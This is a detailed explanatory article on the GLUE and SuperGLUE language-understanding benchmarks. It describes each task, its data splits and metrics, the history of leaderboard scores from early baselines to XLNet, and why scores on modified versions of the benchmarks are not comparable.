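# GLUE and SuperGLUE: what they measure, how they are scored, and why scores on modified versions cannot be compared

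## What are GLUE and SuperGLUE, and why were they built?

GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a set of nine tests of how well a computer system handles written English. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *GLUE*, along with a website that marks each system's answers and ranks the systems on a public leaderboard. A year later, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) argued in *SuperGLUE* that the original had become too easy for the best systems, and introduced a harder set of eight tasks. The tasks in the two sets range from judging whether a sentence is grammatical to working out which person a pronoun refers to, and each set's results are averaged into a single score out of 100. These two scores were the standard measure of progress in language models for several years. They no longer are, though researchers still reuse the tasks.

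GLUE and SuperGLUE are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, data and scoring rules that people use to compare systems. When two systems answer the same questions and are scored by the same rules, the difference between their scores is evidence about the systems, but if the questions differ, they may account for part of that difference.

The examples for each task are divided into three sets. A system learns from the training set, where every example has its correct answer, or label. Its developers use the development set to choose between versions of the system, such as ones with faster or slower learning rates, and the test set to measure the final version's performance. One GLUE task, RTE, has about 2,500 training examples, 276 development examples and 3,000 test examples. The development and test sets have to be separate because a researcher who tries twenty versions and keeps the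 one with the highest development score has partly selected for luck, so that score tends to overstate how well the system will do on new examples.

To get an official GLUE score, researchers run their system on the test sentences and upload its predictions. The GLUE server then scores the predictions against labels that are not in the public download. Nobody had ever published the test labels for four of the nine tasks. The SuperGLUE team limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month, since unlimited attempts would let users fit their systems to the test set by trial and error.

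### Pretraining, fine-tuning and transfer

Most language-understanding systems before 2018 were each designed for and trained on a single dataset, and they performed poorly on text from elsewhere. GLUE's designers wanted to encourage transfer, in which what a model learns from other data or tasks improves its performance on a given task.

The route to transfer that won out has two stages. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, described it in June 2018 for GPT, a model from the company OpenAI. The first stage, pretraining, needs no labels. GPT processed more than 7,000 unpublished books, and the training procedure adjusted its parameters Θ (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make this sum as large as possible:

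$$L_1 = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \ldots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

Each *u* is a token (a word or part of a word), and *P* is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, given the *k* tokens before it. The second stage, fine-tuning, adds a small output layer and continues training on the labelled examples of one task. Training now mainly maximises the log probability of the correct label *y* given the input text, summed over the training set.

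Four months later, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google presented BERT, which follows the same plan but uses a different pretraining method. It selects 15% of the tokens in a passage, hides most of them, and trains the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The model also learns to predict whether one passage really followed another. The pretraining text was about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters, and fine-tuning it on a task with two possible answers adds a layer of only 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 new weights. All the other weights start from their pretrained values, which is why a few thousand labelled examples can be enough.

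### The choices behind GLUE

GLUE's designers built it entirely from established datasets that other researchers had already annotated, choosing them for variety in genre, size and difficulty. The SuperGLUE team later made reuse a formal requirement, on the grounds that newly created datasets carry their own risks. The answers to a public dataset are often public too, so the privately held test labels were valuable.

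GLUE also left the design of the model open, requiring only that a system accept a sentence or a pair of sentences and return a prediction. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018), a toolkit from a few months earlier, was much stricter. The system under test turns each sentence into a fixed list of numbers, and a simple classifier then learns each task from only those numbers. This isolates the quality of the sentence representation, but it also rules out models that compare the words of two sentences directly, a technique that was already essential to the best results in translation and question answering. GLUE's designers also objected to SentEval's tasks, because many concerned sentiment and systems had nearly solved some of the others.

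A third collection, decaNLP, appeared shortly after GLUE's launch. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) recast ten tasks, including translation, summarization and writing database queries, as question answering. A single model had to do all ten with no task-specific parts, and its ten scores added up to a total between 0 and 1,000. The best of the first models scored 571.7. Wang and colleagues thought decaNLP's goal was more ambitious than GLUE's but less immediately practical. GLUE let people keep the methods they already used for each task, and the SuperGLUE paper says this freedom made GLUE a good fit for the work that followed.

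Including small datasets did more than any other design decision to make GLUE favor transfer learning. GLUE's training sets range from 634 examples to 393,000. A model can learn much of a task from scratch with hundreds of thousands of examples, but with 634 it depends heavily on what it has already learned about English. Every task counts equally in the average, so a ten-point gain on the smallest task raises the score as much as a ten-point gain on the largest. The rules allowed a separate model for every task, but the designers expected the small datasets to eventually make that approach uncompetitive.

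### What transfer did for RTE

RTE, or Recognizing Textual Entailment, is one of the small tasks. Each example pairs two texts, and the system decides whether the first entails the second. In one example, the first text is a report that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and the second is that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The second is true, but the first does not entail it. The two answers are about equally common, so always giving the same answer scores about 50%. Wang and colleagues report in the SuperGLUE paper that accuracy on RTE rose from about 56% at GLUE's launch to 86.3% by mid-2019, and that few GLUE tasks gained as much from transfer learning.

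GPT scored only 56.0% on RTE. Radford and colleagues compared this with 61.7% for an older kind of network trained on several tasks together, so 56% is a rather low starting point. Pretraining on thousands of books was not enough by itself to master a task with 2,490 training examples. BERT scored 66.4% in its smaller version and 70.1% in its larger one. On the leaderboard of 19 June 2019, two systems scored 86.3%: MT-DNN, and XLNet, which Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) had just introduced in *XLNet*. Both entries were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, and both had trained on other GLUE tasks before or alongside RTE. XLNet had also pretrained on about 126 gigabytes of text, compared with 13 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia for BERT. The thirty-point rise therefore reflects a combination of transfer and other factors, including ensembling.

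A narrower experiment separates them better. In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) added a step between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on a related task with plenty of labelled data. The SuperGLUE team tried this with BERT, using MultiNLI, an entailment dataset that contributes 393,000 examples to GLUE. Accuracy on the RTE test set rose from 71.6% to 79.0%. Both runs used the same pretrained model and RTE training data, so the 7.4-point gain is a reasonable estimate of how much training on MultiNLI helped with RTE.

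GLUE's first experiments had given the idea more modest support. They used six variants of a BiLSTM, a network that processes a sentence in both directions. The variants differed in whether they could compare two sentences word by word and in whether they represented words with standard word vectors, ELMo (features from a pretrained language model) or CoVe (features from a translation model). For four of the six variants, training one network on all the tasks beat training a separate network for each task. The clearest gain was for an ELMo variant, whose average score rose from 66.5 to 70.0. Both CoVe variants did worse with joint training. The paper calls the overall advantage slight, which seems right.

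Joint training did not drive the next advances either. GPT and BERT each used one pretrained model and fine-tuned a separate copy of it for every task, which is close to the approach GLUE's designers had expected to do worse than joint training. In 2019, joint training returned as an addition to pretraining. For the leaderboard, Yang and colleagues trained XLNet on GLUE's four largest tasks together, then fine-tuned the result on the small ones.

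### From 66.5 to 88.4 in about a year

The SuperGLUE paper gives this history of the official score.

| System | Date | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline with no joint training and no pretraining beyond single words | 2018 | 63.7 |
| ELMo-based model | 2018 | 66.5 |
| GPT | June 2018 | 72.8 |
| BERT | October 2018 | 80.2 |
| XLNet | July 2019 | 88.4 |
| People (estimate) | 2019 | 87.1 |

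The gains are less regular than they look. The 66.5 matches the ELMo model with separate training, but Radford and colleagues gave the previous best as 68.9, for an ELMo model with joint training. Measured from 68.9, GPT's gain was 3.9 points rather than 6.3. The last gain, from BERT to XLNet, compares a single BERT model for each task with an XLNet ensemble.

Still, systems had clearly improved, and GLUE had little room left to distinguish better systems from good ones. XLNet's average was 1.3 points above the estimate for people, and the best systems beat that estimate on four of the nine tasks. Yet the same systems did far worse than people on a diagnostic set of hand-written entailment examples that came with GLUE, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the benchmark had stopped being a useful measure of progress before the underlying problem was solved.

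The SuperGLUE team put out a public call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. Tasks had to be solvable by most college-educated English speakers, need no specialist knowledge and have an automatic score that agreed with human judgement. The team then tested a BERT model and human annotators on the remaining candidates, and dropped those that were too hard for people without long training or too easy for BERT. One task, which asked whether a search query was well formed, was rejected because BERT's score of 82.3% was too close to the human score of 88.4%. The final eight tasks include GLUE's two hardest, RTE and the pronoun task, the latter in a new version. The others added longer passages and question answering. All but one of the eight tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples.

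BERT alone averaged 69.0 on SuperGLUE. The best initial baseline, BERT with extra training on related datasets, averaged 71.5, about 18 points below the estimate of 89.8 for people. SuperGLUE includes only tasks on which BERT trailed people, so the gap reflects that selection as much as any general shortfall in BERT.

### GLUE scores from outside GLUE

Anyone can download the GLUE data and use it differently from the leaderboard. Researchers began doing so early, often for good reasons. Devlin and colleagues reported an official score of 80.5 for BERT, but the average in their paper's table is 82.1 because they left out one task they considered faulty. Phang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the development sets. Yang and colleagues also used the development sets for a direct comparison with BERT, since the leaderboard is not meant for tuning a model or testing its components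 one at a time.

Such choices affect scores. The strongest SuperGLUE baseline scored 74.6 on the development sets and 71.5 on the test sets, although only the examples differed. Many later papers change more than that and still report the result as a "GLUE" score. They remove examples that contain unusual words, shorten or reword the inputs, change the labels, drop whole tasks, or give the model a handful of examples instead of the thousands GLUE supplies. Their scores cannot be compared with BERT's 80.2 because the tests are different.

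## What does each GLUE task test?

In every GLUE task, a system receives one short English text or a pair of them and returns a label or, in one task, a number. CoLA tests whether a single text is grammatical, and SST-2 tests whether a system can identify the sentiment of a single text. MRPC, QQP and STS-B test whether two texts mean the same thing. The other four tasks (MNLI, QNLI, RTE and WNLI) use the format of natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither.

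GLUE's designers changed several of the datasets before including them, and turned two, QNLI and WNLI, into different tasks from the originals. Even the official benchmark therefore contains modified versions of older tests. The sizes below are for the released data, as listed in the Hugging Face and TensorFlow dataset catalogs.

| Task | Training | Development | Test | Balance of answers | Metric |
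|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 8,551 | 1,043 | 1,063 | 70% acceptable | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 | roughly even | accuracy |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 | 68% equivalent | accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | 363,846 | 40,430 | 390,965 | 37% duplicates, but fewer in the test set | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | 5,749 | 1,500 | 1,379 | no classes (a score from 0 to 5) | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
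| MNLI | 392,702 | 9,815 matched, 9,832 mismatched | 9,796 matched, 9,847 mismatched | roughly a third each | accuracy |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 5,463 | 5,463 | even | accuracy |
| RTE | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | roughly even | accuracy |
| WNLI | 635 | 71 | 146 | even in training, 65% "not entailment" in the test set | accuracy |

Some of these numbers differ from those in the GLUE paper. The paper lists one fewer example in RTE's development set and in WNLI's training set. It lists about 7,000 training examples for STS-B, a count that probably includes the development set, and 108,000 for QNLI, which the GLUE team later revised and released again. The four tasks whose test labels had never been public are CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI.

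### Single texts: CoLA and SST-2

CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, tests whether a system can tell acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones. For example, "They can sing" is acceptable, but "many evidence was provided" is not. In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) collected 10,657 sentences from 23 linguistics publications and kept the original author's judgements wherever they could. They left out sentences that only break a rule taught in school, such as the one against ending a sentence with a preposition. Some of the unacceptable sentences are wrong only in meaning, such as "Kim persuaded it to rain".

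About 70% of the sentences in CoLA are acceptable, so a system that always answers "acceptable" is right about that often. GLUE therefore scores CoLA with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for uninformed guessing even when one answer is much more common. Two systems in the GLUE paper scored 0.0 on CoLA.

Warstadt and colleagues drew 530 test sentences from the same 17 publications as the training set and 533 from six others, to check whether a system had learned only patterns specific to the training publications. GLUE reports one score for both sets combined.

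When they built CoLA, Warstadt and colleagues also limited its vocabulary to the 100,000 most frequent words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. If a sentence contained a rarer word, they rewrote it by hand instead of dropping it, so that the corpus kept an example of the construction. For example, they changed "That new handle unscrews easily" to "That new handle detaches easily", because "detach" can appear in the same construction as "unscrew".

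SST-2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review extracts with human judgements of their sentiment. The "2" refers to the two possible answers, positive and negative. Some training examples are only sentence fragments, such as "hide new secretions from the parental units" (negative), although Wang and colleagues describe the data as sentences.

### Similar meanings: MRPC, QQP and STS-B

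The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) consists of sentence pairs that a program extracted from online news. People judged whether the sentences in each pair are equivalent in meaning. In one equivalent pair, both sentences report that a man named Amrozi accused his brother of distorting his evidence, and they differ mainly in where they place the phrase "the witness". Because 68% of the pairs are equivalent, GLUE reports F1 as well as accuracy. F1 combines precision (the share of pairs a system calls equivalent that really are) with recall (the share of equivalent pairs it finds).

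QQP (Quora Question Pairs) tests whether a model can tell if two questions from the question-and-answer website Quora are duplicates. One training pair, labelled "not duplicate", consists of a question about the life of a maths student and one about a Japanese-language exam. Many pairs are harder to judge. Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired people to do the GLUE tasks for *Human vs. Muppet* and found it difficult to write short instructions for QQP that matched the supplied labels. A model can learn how pairs are labelled from 364,000 examples, but their annotators had only 20.

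QQP's test set has a different mix of labels from its training set. Wang and colleagues note this without giving figures, but their published scores set a limit on the difference. One of their models, a BiLSTM with ELMo features and attention, had 87.8% accuracy and an F1 of 83.6 on the development set. On the test set its accuracy was 86.5% and its F1 only 66.1. Let *T* be the share of all pairs that are duplicates and that the model correctly identifies, and let *E* be the share it gets wrong. Then

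$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{2T + E}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{F_1 \, E}{2\,(1 - F_1)}$$

On the test set, *E* is 0.135 and *F*₁ is 0.661, so *T* is about 0.132. The model missed the remaining duplicates, and their share of the pairs can't exceed its error rate, *E*. So at most 0.132 + 0.135, or about 27%, of the test pairs are duplicates, compared with 37% of the whole dataset.

This change lowers F1. When duplicates are rarer, the model finds fewer of them but wrongly flags at least as many of the other pairs, so its precision falls. GLUE scores the task by averaging accuracy and F1, and this score drops from 85.7 on the development set to 76.3 on the test set. That drop alone lowers the average over nine tasks by about one point. A researcher who reports development scores avoids it without having a better model.

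The Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, STS-B, is the only GLUE task whose answer is a number. Its sentence pairs come from news headlines, image and video captions, and NLI data. People rated how similar the two sentences in each pair are, and a system must predict the rating. "A plane is taking off" and "An air plane is taking off" have a rating of 5. The GLUE paper gives the scale as 1 to 5, but ratings in the released data can be as low as 0. GLUE scores the predictions by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely they fit a straight-line relationship with the human ratings, and Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs. Adding one point to every prediction would not change either score.

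### Inference in three labels and in two: MNLI and RTE

MNLI, also written MultiNLI, has the largest training set in GLUE. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took sentences from ten kinds of American English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. They showed each sentence, called the premise, to a paid online worker, who wrote three new sentences, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely correct given the premise (entailment), one possibly correct (neutral) and one definitely incorrect (contradiction), so the three labels are about equally common. A model that always gives the most frequent label scores about 36%.

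For the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian", one worker wrote "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The label is neutral, though one of the four people who later checked the pair chose entailment. Every development and test pair was checked this way, and its final label is the one chosen by at least three of the five people, including the writer. For 1.8% of the pairs, no label had three votes. Williams and colleagues advise against using these pairs in standard evaluations, which is why the development and test sets have slightly fewer than the 10,000 pairs collected for each half.

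The training set and the matched development and test sets cover the same five of the ten genres: fiction, government documents, the magazine *Slate*, telephone calls and travel guides. The mismatched sets use the other five: the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, and short articles about linguistics. Comparing matched and mismatched scores shows how well a system handles genres absent from its MNLI training. The difference was small. The best model that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI alone scored 72.3% on the matched test set and 72.1% on the mismatched one, and the larger BERT model later scored 86.7% and 85.9%.

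RTE combines data from the first, second, third and fifth yearly Recognizing Textual Entailment competitions. Wang and colleagues left out the fourth because its data was not public, and the sixth and seventh because they did not follow the standard NLI format. The texts come from news and Wikipedia.

Some of the RTE competitions had three labels and others had two, so Wang and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into a single label, "not entailment". One example pairs the headline "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet" with "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq". This would be a contradiction under MNLI's labels, but in RTE it has the same label as a pair of unrelated statements. A system can therefore do well on RTE even if it can't tell a contradicted statement from an unsupported one.

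Merging the competitions also mixed labels of uneven quality. Nangia and Bowman report that agreement between the original annotators was 80% for the first competition, 89.2% for the second, 87.8% for the third and 97.0% for the fifth. The development set has only 277 examples, so each one accounts for 0.36 points of accuracy.

### QNLI: question answering turned into sentence pairs

QNLI comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), in which a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and a question about it, then picks out the exact words that answer the question. In QNLI, the system sees the question and only one sentence from the paragraph, and decides whether that sentence contains the answer. One example pairs the question "When did the third Digimon series begin?" with a sentence about how dark the series is. The sentence gives no date, so the correct label is "not entailment".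 The label names come from NLI, although a sentence cannot really entail a question. Nangia and Bowman describe the task as answer-sentence selection.

Wang and colleagues chose which pairs to keep by measuring how similar each sentence was to the question. If they had kept every pairing of a question with a sentence from its paragraph, most would have been negative, and many would have been easy to reject because the sentence had little in common with the question. They measured similarity using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words so that words with related meanings have similar lists. Averaging the vectors of the words in a text gives one vector for the whole text, and the closeness of two such vectors is a rough measure of how similar the texts are.

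They then selected equal numbers of two kinds of case. In one, the sentence most similar to the question did not contain the answer. In the other, it did, but another sentence was almost as similar. Sentences with and without the answer can therefore both closely resemble the question, so a system cannot do well just by picking sentences that share the question's vocabulary.

This selection makes QNLI harder in one way than a random sample of SQuAD sentences would be, but QNLI is easier in another way than SQuAD itself because the system does not have to find the exact answer. A QNLI accuracy therefore cannot be converted into a SQuAD score. The accuracy also depends on the word vectors used to select the sentences, because a different set would have ranked the sentences differently and produced a different test.

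### WNLI: pronoun puzzles turned into sentence pairs

WNLI is based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles that experts wrote by hand so that simple statistical cues would not solve them. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "The trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because it was too large." A reader knows that "it" is the trophy, and that changing "large" to "small" would make "it" the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the solver needs to know something about trophies and suitcases.

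The conversion to an inference pair has three steps. The original sentence becomes the premise. The part containing the pronoun ("it was too large") becomes a template for the hypothesis. Putting each possible referent in place of the pronoun then gives one hypothesis per referent, and only the correct referent produces an entailment. The two versions of the trophy sentence produce four examples:

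| Last word of the premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| large | The trophy was too large. | entailment |
| large | The suitcase was too large. | not entailment |
| small | The trophy was too small. | not entailment |
| small | The suitcase was too small. | entailment |

In the original challenge, a system has to choose whether the pronoun refers to the trophy or the suitcase. In WNLI, it judges each pair of premise and hypothesis separately, so it can answer "not entailment" to both hypotheses for the same premise and get one right without deciding what the pronoun refers to. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a WNLI score has no systematic relation to a score on the original puzzles.

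#### Why memorising the training set backfires

Closely related examples are split between the training and development sets. Some have the same premise but name different referents, like the first two rows of the table. Others have the same hypothesis, because the word that changes is outside the part of the premise that the hypothesis repeats. For example, in the invented puzzle "Anna lent Beth money, so she expected to be repaid," the hypothesis "Anna expected to be repaid" follows. If "lent" becomes "owed", the same hypothesis no longer follows.

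Suppose the "lent" version is in the training set and the "owed" version is in the development set. A model that has memorised the first will recognise the hypothesis and answer "entailment", which is now wrong. Memorising more of the training data therefore lowers a model's score on such examples. Random guessing gets about half of the development set right, but two of the jointly trained models in the GLUE paper scored 9.9%, or 7 out of 71. Reversing all their answers would have raised the score to 90.1% without making them any better at resolving pronouns, so the development set is a poor guide for choosing between versions of a system.

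#### Why 65.1% is so common

The WNLI test examples come from a separate collection of puzzles based on fiction books, which the creators of the original Winograd Schema Challenge shared privately. Of the 146 test pairs, 95 have the label "not entailment", so a system that always gives that answer scores 65.1%.

The imbalance probably comes from the conversion. A puzzle with two possible referents produces one pair with each label, but a puzzle with three produces one "entailment" pair and two "not entailment" pairs. The training set is balanced, so training on it does not bias a model toward the more common test label.

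None of the first GLUE baselines beat 65.1% on WNLI. Wang and colleagues replaced the baselines' WNLI predictions with the same answer for every example, which is why every row of their results has the same WNLI score. BERT's leaderboard entry also has 65.1%, so these scores don't show how the systems differ.

Kocijan and colleagues reported the first model to beat the constant strategy. They turned each test pair back into a pronoun puzzle, hid the pronoun and had BERT estimate how probable each noun was in the gap. If the noun in the hypothesis was the most probable, the answer was "entailment". Without further training, BERT scored 65.8% with this method, which is one more correct answer than the constant strategy gets. Fine-tuning it on 2.4 million puzzle-like sentences from Wikipedia and about 1,300 easier pronoun puzzles raised the score to 74.7%. They used none of WNLI's own training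 data, because its examples overlap. Most of the gain came from the fine-tuning, which the change of format made possible.

### The diagnostic set

GLUE's hand-written diagnostic set can be used to show which features of language a system handles badly, and does not count towards the average. Wang and colleagues listed these features, found sentences to illustrate them, and edited each sentence to make a pair that shared most of its words. They took 100 pairs each from news articles, the discussion site Reddit, Wikipedia and research papers on computational linguistics, and made up another 150.

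Each of the 550 sentence pairs gives two examples, because either sentence can be the premise. (The released file has 1,104 examples rather than 1,100.) One pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The first does not entail the second, since the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight, but the second entails the first. This pair has tags for quantifiers and double negation. The tags fall into four broad categories: word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge of the world. An example can have tags from more than one category.

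The diagnostic set has no training data, so systems use what they learned from MNLI. Its labels are 42% entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction, and the metric is R₃, a three-class version of the Matthews correlation. To test whether the hypotheses alone were enough to predict the labels, Wang and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on only the hypotheses of MNLI and a similar dataset. These scored 36.4% and 32.7% on the diagnostic set, close to chance.

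The best of the first baselines scored 28 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is uninformed guessing. Six language researchers averaged 80 on a sample of 100 examples. The best baseline scored 85 on examples about universal quantifiers, where a word such as "all" often reveals the answer, but −26, worse than guessing, on restrictive modifiers, which narrow down what the speaker is talking about. Finishing all the homework due today does not entail finishing all of one's homework, but getting rid of "all those pesky bedbugs" does entail getting rid of all those bedbugs, because "pesky" is not restrictive.

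Models often erred by treating the removal of a word as a sign of entailment. "I have a pet squirrel" does entail "I have a pet", but "I have no pet squirrels" does not entail "I have no pets".

Wang and colleagues chose the diagnostic examples to illustrate particular features, so a system's score on them does not estimate how well it handles ordinary text. They recommend comparing different systems on the same category, and advise against comparing one system's scores across categories, because some categories may have harder examples than others.

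### What GLUE leaves out

The texts in GLUE are short. MNLI's premises average 22 words, and although a few are much longer, no task requires following an argument or a story over several pages. QNLI, which was converted from SQuAD, provides less context than the original because it pairs each question with one sentence instead of a paragraph.

Every answer in GLUE is a label or a number, so the benchmark does not test translation, summarization or writing an answer to a question. It does not test dialogue either. MNLI includes lines from telephone and face-to-face conversations, but a system is given each line without the rest of the conversation and does not have to reply.

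All the data is in English, and MNLI's premises are meant to represent American English. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the training sets do not cover every dialect of English that a system might need to handle.

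## What does each SuperGLUE task test?

SuperGLUE has four question-answering tasks (BoolQ, COPA, MultiRC and ReCoRD), two inference tasks (CB and RTE), one task about word meanings (WiC) and one about pronouns (WSC). RTE has the same data as in GLUE, and WSC uses the same kind of puzzle as WNLI, in a different format. The other six tasks are not in GLUE. The sizes below are for the released files, as davzoku listed them in *Convert dataset to Parquet*, an update to the Hugging Face copy of SuperGLUE.

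| Task | Training | Development | Test | Answer | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 3,270 | 3,245 | yes or no | accuracy |
| CB | 250 | 56 | 250 | entailment, neutral or contradiction | accuracy and F1 |
| COPA | 400 | 100 | 500 | one of two alternatives | accuracy |
| MultiRC | 27,243 | 4,848 | 9,693 | true or false for each suggested answer | F1 and exact match |
| ReCoRD | 100,730 | 10,000 | 10,000 | a name from the article | F1 and exact match |
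| RTE | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | entailment or not | accuracy |
| WiC | 5,428 | 638 | 1,400 | same meaning or not | accuracy |
| WSC | 554 | 104 | 146 | whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | accuracy |

The MultiRC row counts suggested answers, of which each question has about five. The training set has only about 5,100 questions.

Three of the tasks use much longer texts than GLUE does. BoolQ passages average 108 tokens and MultiRC passages average 14.5 sentences, while ReCoRD uses news articles. CB, COPA and WSC have smaller training sets than any GLUE task, which makes transfer even more important. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on SWAG, a larger dataset similar to COPA, before fine-tuning it on COPA's 400 examples, its accuracy on the 100-question development set rose from 69% to 78%, a gain of only nine questions.

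### How the team chose the tasks

The SuperGLUE team rejected some of the roughly 30 proposals because of their licences, and many medical datasets because they required the owner's permission. It rejected others, such as the conversational question-answering dataset QuAC, because their formats were so unusual that it expected people to spend their time designing special models for them.

The team also dropped tasks on which its BERT baseline did better than people or nearly as well. These are four of them:

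| Rejected task | Metric | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora Insincere Questions | F1 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| PAWS-Wiki (paraphrases) | accuracy | 91.9 | 84 |
| GAP (pronouns), simplified | F1 | 91.0 | 94.9 |
| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing, simplified | F1 | 55.0 | 60.2 |

The gap between BERT and people could be small because people also did poorly, as on Quora Insincere Questions, and not because BERT had mastered the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the human scores depended on how clear their instructions were. The filter therefore favoured tasks that people could learn from short instructions. The team also tested some tasks in a simplified form. In the original GAP, for example, a system has to find the names that a pronoun might refer to, but the team supplied those names.

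Another rejected task shows how much a modification can change a score. A system had to decide whether the second of two snippets from plays continued the first. The answer was "no" for 90% of the pairs, and BERT had an F1 of 51.9. On a version with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, its F1 was 88.4.

### Question answering: BoolQ, MultiRC, ReCoRD and COPA

In BoolQ, a system reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a yes/no question about it. One question is whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product. The passage names Coca-Cola as the bottler, so the answer is no.

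The questions in *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) are real Google searches that began with one of 13 words, such as "did" or "is", and returned a Wikipedia page among the first five results. For each question, an annotator found a passage that answered it and marked the answer. The people who typed the questions had not seen the passages, so questions and passages often share little wording. By Clark and colleagues' count, a system could answer only 38.7% of the questions by recognising a paraphrase. To answer whether the television series *Designated Survivor* was filmed in the White House, a system has to combine the passage's statement that filming takes place in Toronto with the knowledge that the White House is not there.

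About 62% of the training answers are "yes", so a system that always answers yes is right about that often. Each answer comes from a single annotator. When three of the researchers checked 110 examples, they agreed with 90% of the answers. Of the other 11, six were debatable and five were mistakes. Even a perfect reader would therefore probably score well below 100%.

MultiRC tests whether a system can combine information from several sentences. In one passage, one of Susan's five friends can't come to her party because she is sick, but all five turn up on the day. The question is whether the sick friend recovered, and the correct answers include "Yes, she recovered" and "Yes, she was at Susan's party". The system judges each suggested answer separately. It cannot rely on elimination, because the number of correct answers varies.

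The passages come from seven kinds of text, including news, fiction, school science books and reports on the 9/11 attacks. For *Looking Beyond the Surface*, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to write questions that required more than one sentence from the passage to answer. They then showed other workers each question with only one of the required sentences, and dropped the question if most of them could answer it.

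The released data probably also includes some easier questions that can be answered without combining several sentences. The dataset's website, *MultiRC*, gives a total of about 10,000 questions, of which about 6,000 need several sentences. The full training, development and test sets listed in *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) add up to 9,872 questions, which is close to the website's total.

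MultiRC has two metrics. F1 is calculated over all the suggested answers pooled together, while exact match is the percentage of questions for which the system judges every suggested answer correctly. BERT had an F1 of 70.5 on the development set but an exact match of only 24.7%.

ReCoRD is a fill-in-the-blank task based on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The system reads an article and a sentence with a name missing, then chooses the name from those in the article. In one example, the article is about Puerto Rico's vote for US statehood, and the sentence describes people who can say "Don't blame me, I didn't vote for them" when discussing the ____ presidency. The answer is "US". An article may refer to the same person or place in several ways, and all of them count as correct. Exact match requires one of these forms in full, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

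COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, tests reasoning about cause and effect. Given "My body cast a shadow over the grass", the system has to choose whether the more likely cause is that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. In other questions, it chooses the more likely effect. People wrote all the examples, on topics from blogs and an encyclopedia of photography.

According to Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, the original dataset has 500 development questions and 500 test questions, and the correct alternative's position is random, so guessing scores 50%. SuperGLUE has 400 training examples and 100 development examples, which together match the size of the original development set. A COPA result from before SuperGLUE may therefore come from a system that trained on all 500 development questions. According to *SemEval 2012 Task 7* (2012), COPA's creators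 replaced the 26 questions on which two people disagreed, so the test contains few questions that people find unclear.

### Inference: CB and RTE

CB, short for CommitmentBank, tests whether a system can tell how strongly a writer or speaker is committed to a claim. In one example, the text ends with "Would you say that Abie was clever?", and the hypothesis is "Abie was clever". The correct label is neutral, because the question does not commit the speaker to either answer. The hypothesis is always a clause from the text, so a system cannot find the answer by checking whether the hypothesis's words appear in the text.

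de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser (2019), in *The CommitmentBank*, collected 1,200 such texts from the *Wall Street Journal*, British fiction and telephone calls. In each one, the clause is part of a question, a negated sentence, a condition or a statement with a word such as "might". People rated how certain the author was about the clause, from −3 (certain that it is false) to 3 (certain that it is true).

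To turn the ratings into labels, the SuperGLUE version keeps a text only if at least 80% of its ratings fall in the same range. (The description in the Hugging Face copy gives the threshold as 85%.) *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2019) gives the ranges as 1 to 3 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −3 to −1 for contradiction. CB therefore contains only 556 of the CommitmentBank's 1,200 texts, and a score on it does not show how well a system handles the cases on which people disagreed.

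The filter also left only 37 neutral examples, probably because neutral has the narrowest range. Of these, 16 are in the test set and five are in the development set. CB's F1 is the average of a separate F1 for each label, so the neutral label accounts for a third of it. If a system answers just one of the five neutral development examples differently, its score can change noticeably.

The SuperGLUE team split CB's 556 examples into its own training, development and test sets, so its paper leaves CB out when it compares BERT with the best earlier results on several tasks.

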